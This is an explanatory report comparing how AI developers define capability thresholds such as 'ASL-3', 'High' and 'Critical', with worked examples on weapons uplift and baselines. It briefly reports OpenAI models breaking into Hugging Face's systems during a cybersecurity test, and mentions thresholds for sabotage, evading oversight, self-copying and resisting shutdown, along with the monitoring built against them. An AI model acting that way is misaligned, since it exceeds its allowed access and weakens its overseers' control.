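# What "High", "Critical" and "ASL-3" Mean at Different AI Developers, and the Efforts to Agree on Common Terms

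## What is a capability threshold, and why does each developer write its own?

A capability threshold describes something an AI model might become able to do that would call for more testing or stronger protection. Developers write thresholds in advance as a central part of their safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies building the most capable AI models say which abilities could lead to severe harm and how they will respond when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed within a year. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

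All twelve policies describe protections against misuse, and nine contain capability thresholds. Each company has its own short names, such as "High", "Critical" or "ASL-3". The names refer to an ability at one company, and to a level of risk or a set of protections at another.

### If a model can do X, protect it with Y

A framework works as a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will protect it with Y and hold it back until Y is ready. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives a simple example of X, the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Y might be filters that block such requests, plus computer security good enough to keep a thief from copying the model. If the model has the ability before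 the filters work, the developer delays the release, and perhaps the rest of the training too.

Companies settle this beforehand mostly because defences of this kind can take a long time to build. A company needs to know what it is building them for before the dangerous model exists, but it does not want to pay for them years before its models have dangerous capabilities.

In early August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, and it slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Treating a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot rule it out is called a precautionary designation. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity,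 after expert-led trials in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

Meanwhile OpenAI had been building the required safeguards. In its cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring that can halt unauthorized actions, and at first it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the evidence. Outside experts took part in the testing, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, determined that the model had crossed it and decided how much protection was enough.

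Safeguards fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards protect against misuse by people who have access to the model. They include trained refusals, automated filters, and limits on who may use which functions. Security safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so a model can be dangerous even if the developer never sells access to it. That is why some thresholds apply while a model is still being trained.

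Outsiders learn about most of this from the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic used the older name "model card" and promised one for each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. A company usually states in the card which of its own thresholds it believes the model has reached.

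### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, then called ARC Evals, under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic adopted both the idea and the name, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). That policy based its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. The AI Safety Levels are numbered sets of precautions that grow stricter as models become more capable.

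Anthropic pointed out that its analogy with biosafety levels is imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels deal with systems that nobody had built. The company therefore took an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only the level for its current models and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before training models that would come close to it.

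On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which was based on risk. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, both before and after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, started from capabilities instead. Its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Within about a year, three companies had built frameworks for the same purpose from three different starting points, and their labels differ as a result.

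The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) turned the practice of a few companies into a general expectation. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more joined later. Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and check how close its models were to reaching them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it.

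These promises are voluntary, and each signatory sets its own thresholds. A closing note says that companies may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. One signatory could therefore define a threshold as a particular ability, another could define it as an estimated probability of disaster, and both would be keeping their promises. The note adds only that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The text does not require that a breach at one company also count as a breach at another.

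Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that thresholds "need to be interoperable", so that they protect others as well as the company that sets them. On interoperability, the companies promised only to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards.

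There were good reasons to leave the matter open. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have decades of flight data. AI developers have no such record, and in 2024 nobody could have given sixteen companies an evidence-based number. The companies could still do threat modelling, which means tracing step by step how a particular kind of attacker might use a model to cause a disaster. Each company did this largely with its own staff and advisers, and arrived at its own list of abilities to watch.

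Developers did not agree on how large a disaster to consider either. Anthropic's first policy dealt with events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses tens of billions of dollars for economic damage and acknowledges that developers have no standard figure.

Developers also revise their frameworks, so a label's meaning can depend on its date as well as the company using it. OpenAI used "high" and "critical" to grade risk in 2023, but has used them to grade capability since the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again, because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds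 it had imagined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, lists updates to two of the company's thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### Three kinds of threshold

Whatever names they use, frameworks define their thresholds by what the model can do, what people could bring about with it, or how much risk remains after safeguards.

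A capability threshold in the strict sense depends only on what the model can do. One way a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, is by being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Testers can check such abilities fairly directly, which helps explain why most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. But an ability is an indirect measure of danger, since the same ability does more harm in some settings than in others.

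An outcome threshold is based on a model's effects in the world. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. In one scenario, small groups of people with low or moderate skill learn enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. This kind of threshold relies on measuring uplift, which is how much greater someone's chance of causing harm is with the model than without it.

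A residual-risk threshold is based on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, only a model with a "post-mitigation score" of medium or below could be released to the public, however high its score was before mitigation. Developers can also state a risk threshold as a number, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given loss of life. That would tie the decision most closely to the harm itself, but no one can yet estimate such probabilities for AI with much confidence. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to check, but it serves at best as a first filter, because small models can have dangerous abilities and large ones may have none.

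The same model can cross one kind of threshold and stay below another. Astra met OpenAI's Critical capability threshold, but OpenAI released it because the company judged that the risk remaining after safeguards was low enough. In the pathogen example, a model that gives clear instructions for a dangerous procedure crosses a capability threshold. It may not cross Meta's outcome threshold if the attacker could get equally good help from other tools, and its residual risk may be acceptable if filters stop nearly every such request. Companies that give different verdicts on similar models may therefore still agree about what the models can do.

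### Compared with what?

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and developers choose different ones. Some tie it to a fixed date. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's first policy used the search engines and textbooks of 2023. Others let the baseline change over time. Microsoft counts current tools and information, including models that anyone can download, and Meta also counts other companies' leading models.

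The choice of comparison tools can decide the result. Suppose a new model gives about the same help with a weapon as a free model released last year. It adds almost nothing compared with today's tools, but it may add a great deal compared with those from 2021.

A moving baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If five models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the total increase is ten points. Anthropic argued in 2023 that other companies' models should be left out of the comparison because a catastrophic risk from rivals' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one. The objection to a fixed baseline is that it can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones release what they like, and that it ignores changes in the world's dangers that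 are unrelated to AI.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after announcing the change publicly and checking that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The company also promises to stay more protective than the competitor.

### The three main domains

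Frameworks concentrate on harms that would be severe, hard to reverse and plausibly traceable to a model. METR found that three of these harms recur most often.

Biological and chemical weapons come first in most of the documents. Developers fear that a model could let people with modest training make weapons that until now took a team of specialists, or could help specialists make new ones. They also worry that models could automate or strengthen cyberattacks on systems such as critical infrastructure. Nearly every company on METR's list covers both domains in some form. The companies differ more on other risks. Google DeepMind, for example, also tracks harmful manipulation, and the Canadian company Cohere lists malware and discriminatory outputs.

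Automated AI research differs from the other dangerous abilities because its harm is indirect. A model that can do the work of expert AI researchers could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability and leave companies and governments less time to prepare. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it, but Meta's framework does not cover it. The threshold is also hard to apply to a single model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that the company does not consider this model to have met the threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. An amendment to the company's share prospectus says that Anthropic has met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner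 points out that both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research.

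## What do "ASL-3", "High" and "Critical" name at each developer?

Anthropic uses "ASL-3" for a set of protections, while OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" for levels of a model's ability. Google DeepMind includes "critical" in the name of each of its main thresholds, and Meta has used it for a danger that safeguards cannot remove. Readers also need to know whether a developer took its safeguards into account before assigning a label, and what the label obliges the developer to do.

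### Anthropic: protections already in place

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains four thresholds, none of which has an ASL number. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to carry out sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

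Anthropic uses "ASL-3" in its own plans for the two weapons thresholds. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". These consist of filters that screen out dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, constant testing for ways around the filters, and security controls. For models that could help a well-funded team make new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses. Its plans for sabotage and automated research have no ASL number. They include logging all critical AI development work inside the company and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour.

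"An ASL-3 model" means a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 protections. The label refers to the safeguards themselves, so asking whether it applies before or after safeguards makes no sense. It also does not prove that the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution.

Until February 2026, a model that crossed certain thresholds had to move up to an ASL with stricter protections. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, ended this for future models, and Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe the protections on its existing models. It had found it "overly rigid" to list controls in advance for abilities that no model yet had. For those abilities, it wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This is harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls because someone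 has to judge the argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment.

In versions 3.1 to 3.4, Anthropic reworded the thresholds for automated research and new weapons and adjusted the rules for its Risk Reports, but did not change the ASLs. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and they cover all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place and discusses whether it believes its models have crossed any of the four thresholds.

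The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments for when a model crosses a threshold. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

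The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. It recommends that any developer past this threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This would require controls that bind even the company's chief executive, and probably security at about level 4 on the scale for protecting model weights devised by RAND, an American research organization. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, internal logs, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

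Anthropic has promised to go further in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay its own work until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and again delay if necessary. Anthropic's response to the threshold therefore depends partly on what it knows about other companies.

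Anthropic's system cards add two more labels, CB-1 for the known-weapons threshold and CB-2 for the new-weapons threshold. The numbers only distinguish the two thresholds, so CB-2 is unrelated to ASL-2, the lighter protections that came before ASL-3. The older threshold names were even easier to misread. Before the rewrite, Anthropic matched both its weapons threshold, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and its research threshold, AI R&D-4, to the ASL-3 security standard. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

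### OpenAI: levels of ability

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it significantly increases a danger that already exists, for example by making terrorist attacks with known biological agents more likely. It has Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

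OpenAI assigns the High and Critical labels before it considers safeguards. Better filters do not remove a label, so Astra was still Critical when OpenAI released it. OpenAI separately judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends what protection a model needs. Company leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

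What High triggers depends on the domain:

- **Biology and chemistry:** OpenAI requires strong security for the model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.
- **Cybersecurity:** It requires both of these, and also safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company.
- **AI self-improvement:** It requires only the security controls.

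A reader who learns that a model is "High" therefore still needs to ask "in what?" before drawing any conclusion about its safeguards.

In all three domains, the main consequence of Critical is that OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards when it wrote version 2, so it committed to "halt further development" until it had.

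Astra was the first test of this rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and extra encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began to monitor all uses of Astra in which the model could act through software tools, including during training and testing.

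OpenAI had already paused part of its training after a separate incident. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The pause lasted two weeks while OpenAI strengthened its research environments, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for the new security controls, and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical.

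In practice, "halt further development" meant that OpenAI stopped some work, continued smaller experiments under tighter controls, and resumed the rest once it considered the controls good enough. This may well be consistent with the written rule, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, and OpenAI decides what those are. Still, someone who had read only the 2025 text might have expected a complete stop.

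OpenAI also introduced a trigger that uses neither its High nor its Critical label. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model that the company had assessed as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

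OpenAI promised in the same announcement to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. Axios reported this rewrite, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes protections for three stages: research, use inside the company and release to the public. The April 2025 text remains the source for the definitions of High and Critical, and OpenAI used its wording when it designated Astra.

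### Google DeepMind: "critical" in every main threshold

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The company assesses its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) before counting any safeguards, as OpenAI does with its own levels.

The framework contains five critical capability levels (CCLs). Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which the company describes as exploratory. The other two concern AI research, one for accelerating it and one for automating it. All five have "level 1" in their names, and version 3.1 contains no level 2. "Critical" marks the point where a domain's most serious requirements begin, and does not rank a CCL above or below others in the same domain.

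By its general definition, a Critical Capability Level (CCL) at Google DeepMind is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. A CCL marks an added risk of severe harm, which need not be a new kind of harm. A model that made familiar attacks much more damaging could therefore reach a CCL at Google DeepMind, while OpenAI would normally label it High. The exception is the CCL for automating AI research, which describes an ability much like the one OpenAI calls Critical.

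Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each CCL, so that it has time to react before a model reaches the CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response. If it concludes that the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold.

Once a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google DeepMind must build safeguards against misuse, test them, and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model. This requirement doesn't cover use inside the company, except for high-risk uses of models that reach one of the two AI research CCLs. Unlike OpenAI's Critical label, a Google DeepMind CCL imposes no requirements on further development other than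 security against theft.

For security, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which Anthropic also refers to. It recommends "level 2+" for the three misuse CCLs, which is the second level plus extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It recommends level 3 for speeding up AI research and level 4 for automating it. These recommendations are for the whole field, and the company believes that they achieve little unless all leading developers follow them. It allows itself less security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. In its decisions on misuse safeguards, it may also judge that its own release adds little risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

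Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the CCLs. One covers help with weapons that could cause significant rather than severe harm. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control. A model at a tracked level goes through a lighter version of the same process, without a safety case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but criticized the new governance section as thin and objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

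### How the three companies label faster AI research

Automated AI research is a convenient domain for comparing the labels because all three companies describe much the same danger and give at least some indication of what pace of AI progress would be too fast.

Anthropic has a single threshold, which a model can cross in two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Or overall AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The doubling is measured against the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

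Doubling the rate of progress means more than doubling the yearly gain, because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the rate, one year brings two years' progress, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic also warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

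OpenAI classes a model as High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's lower CCL requires AI progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. Its higher CCL requires a model that can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

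Suppose AI progress becomes three times as fast as before and seems likely to accelerate. This would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower CCL, but it would not meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Under OpenAI's rules it would probably count as High and call for better security. Anthropic would have to carry out its plans for automated research, and Google DeepMind would recommend security level 3. Anthropic could therefore report the same facts as "threshold crossed", OpenAI as "High" and Google DeepMind as "critical".

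### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

The 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* grades a model's risk in the setting where Meta plans to release it. The risk is Moderate if the model gives no significant help towards a catastrophic scenario, in which case Meta may release it. The risk is High if the model gives significant help but would not make the scenario possible. Meta then limits access to a small research team until safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate. The risk is Critical if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario and Meta cannot mitigate this in the planned release, in which case Meta stops development.

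Meta's definition of Critical therefore takes safeguards into account. A model as capable as Astra could avoid the label at Meta if the company had effective safeguards for it, whereas OpenAI would keep its label on the model however good the safeguards were. By definition, Meta cannot release a model that it rates Critical.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 uses a four-step scale similar to the one OpenAI used in 2023. Microsoft tests models for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and rates each ability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. Models rated low or medium may go ahead with ordinary safeguards, while those rated high or critical need further review and stronger protection before release. Although Microsoft calls these ratings risk levels, it bases them on what the model can do.

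Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, uses "Critical" as Google DeepMind does. Amazon calls each of its thresholds a "Critical Capability Threshold" and commits to putting suitable safeguards in place before releasing a model that has crossed one.

xAI, the developer of Grok, took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 and set some of its limits as test scores. Before releasing a system, it wanted the system to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions about dangerous subjects. It also wanted the system to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the same questions can check such limits, which is a real advantage. But the first score depends on how well the system refuses, and so on its safeguards. It gives no indication of what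 the underlying model could do if someone removed them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework uses red lines to mark intolerable risks and yellow lines to mark early warnings. Developers can release models below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. Models between the lines need stronger safeguards and more controlled release, and crossing a red line means suspending development or release. The framework sets its lines based on a model's abilities, the setting it works in, and the people or systems that might cause the harm. Like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the yellow line gives a developer time to act.

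The frameworks differ in the names they use and in whether they set conditions for halting development plans. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found such conditions in eight of the twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's and xAI's policies were among the four without them.

### How a label's meaning changes between versions

OpenAI's "High" has changed the most. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored critical. Since April 2025, OpenAI has assigned the label without taking safeguards into account, and it regularly releases High models. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Someone who knew only the 2023 definitions would think OpenAI had released a model it considered too dangerous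 to release. Under the old system, OpenAI could have rated the same model high before safeguards and medium after them.

Version 2 also removed the two lower levels, Low and Medium. This is defensible, since every new model would be at least Medium anyway and OpenAI had no objection to releasing Medium models. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* still criticizes the change, because the four levels made it easier to think about how far a model had moved towards the dangerous end. With only High and Critical left, the framework no longer distinguishes between models below High.

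At the same time, OpenAI split its earlier category "model autonomy" into three. Only one of them, AI self-improvement, kept High and Critical levels. The other two, which cover long independent action and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, became research topics without such levels. An old score for model autonomy therefore has no exact equivalent today.

At Anthropic, "ASL-3" has changed meaning several times. In 2023 the term applied to models as well as safeguards, and a model could reach ASL-3 by being able to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted ASL to safeguards. It also made this ability a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level originally described, did not require ASL-3 protections.

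Anthropic revised the ASL-3 security standard again on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first put the protections into use. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covered, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a general method for getting around the filters than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change meant that "ASL-3 security" covered fewer attackers at the end of May 2025 than at the beginning.

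Google DeepMind has kept the name CCL throughout. Its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the September 2025 version sharpened the CCL definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment. The April 2026 version added tracked levels, so a model that has reached no CCL may still have reached a tracked level, which has its own safeguards. "No CCL reached" is therefore less reassuring on its own than it was when CCLs were the framework's only capability levels.

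### What "critical" means in each framework

Anthropic, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have no level called "critical". The other developers use the word in the following ways.

| Developer and version | What "critical" describes | Safeguards counted? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | The highest of four levels of risk | Scored both without and with them | No further development if the score with safeguards is still critical |
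| OpenAI, since April 2025 | An ability that could create a new kind of severe threat | No | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Any main threshold, where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm | No | A safety case before release, and a recommended level of security |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Any capability threshold in the framework | No | Suitable safeguards before release |
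| Microsoft, February 2025 | The highest of four risk ratings for a dangerous ability | No | Further review and stronger safeguards before release |
| Meta, 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, in a way Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release | Yes | An end to development |

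## Do the chemical and biological weapons thresholds mark the same danger?

The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mark much the same danger, a model that would enable people to make chemical or biological weapons they could not make alone. The upper thresholds have less in common. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a model that helps create new weapons, but their descriptions only partly overlap, and Google DeepMind has no such threshold. The companies also want different amounts of evidence before they treat a threshold as crossed.

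### Known weapons

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies' wording and found that the lower thresholds have the same general meaning. They warned, however, that this agreement is only in the text. The table below uses Anthropic's wording of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
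|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| With which weapons | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Known biological or chemical threats" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain the weapon and use it | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create it | Enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
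| Compared with what | The threshold names no baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | The threshold names no baseline |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe potential attackers by their skill, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources. The difference seldom matters, since an untrained attacker usually has little money. It does matter for a skilled biologist working alone on a small budget, who fits Google DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's, and for a rich group with no scientists, which fits OpenAI's but perhaps not Google DeepMind's.

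The thresholds also cover slightly different weapons. Only Google DeepMind still includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's thresholds also covered before its 2026 rewrite. Anthropic counts help with obtaining and using a weapon, while OpenAI's definition covers only creating one. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that its threshold for High was whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Unlike OpenAI's framework, that version leaves out chemical weapons and requires the harm to be severe.

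The largest uncertainty is how much help a model must give to reach a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 version, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to succeed, or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second.

The three companies' phrases can also lead to different conclusions about the same result. Suppose an attack has two steps, one that takes knowledge and one that takes practical skill, and a novice has a 10% chance of completing the first and a 1% chance of completing the second. The chance of completing both is 0.1%. If a model raises the first chance to 80% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance becomes 0.8%. The novice is then eight times as likely to succeed, but the absolute increase is 0.7 percentage points.

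Anthropic could reasonably call this significant help. OpenAI would have to decide whether the model "enables" novices when 99 out of 100 who get past the first step still fail at the second. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how many people would try and how much harm each success would do to judge whether the additional harm was severe.

Most tests measure knowledge, so they do little to show whether the thresholds mark the same danger. Anterola and colleagues found no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the later, practical stages, which is one reason they could not propose a numerical minimum threshold for biology. The Frontier Model Forum has published a brief on biosafety thresholds, but the three companies still write their thresholds separately.

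### Compared with 2021, 2023 or today

OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed, unlike the moving, or marginal, baselines that Microsoft and Meta use.

The choice of year matters even among fixed baselines. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so when OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, almost all the help that a modern chatbot gives counts as uplift. Anthropic now uses a fixed year only in its threshold for new weapons, where the baseline is a world with "the best AI models as of 2023". Its first policy used search engines and textbooks as the baseline. The 2023 baseline includes capable chatbots, so less of a new model's help counts as uplift. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons gives no year, and it is unclear what "significantly help" is measured against.

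Google DeepMind's sentence on weapons does not make its baseline clear either. Anterola and colleagues report that the company's cyber threshold uses a comparison "without generative AI". If its weapons threshold uses the same comparison, its baseline is close to OpenAI's.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In an invented example, a novice attempting a dangerous task would succeed 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 3% with the best AI of 2023, and 9% with what anyone can download today. A new model raises the figure to 10%, and its developer treats a gain of five percentage points as meaningful. The gain is nine points over 2021 and seven over 2023, so the model crosses the threshold with either baseline. Compared with today's tools the gain is one point, so the model stays below the threshold, although the novice's chance of success with it is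 still 10%.

The same example shows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. If four more companies each release a model that adds four points, the novice's chance reaches 26%, yet no model has crossed the threshold under the marginal baseline. If 200 people a year made the attempt, the expected number of successes would rise from 2 with 2021 tools to 52. A company could detect this rise by adding up all the gains since a set date, but it would then be using a fixed baseline.

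Anthropic separates the two questions to some extent. It does not define its weapons thresholds by what competitors offer, but when it decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may use the marginal argument that its own share of the industry's risk is small. If it relies partly on this argument and judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must approve it, and so must the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. These rules should make the gradual rise visible, though they do not stop it.

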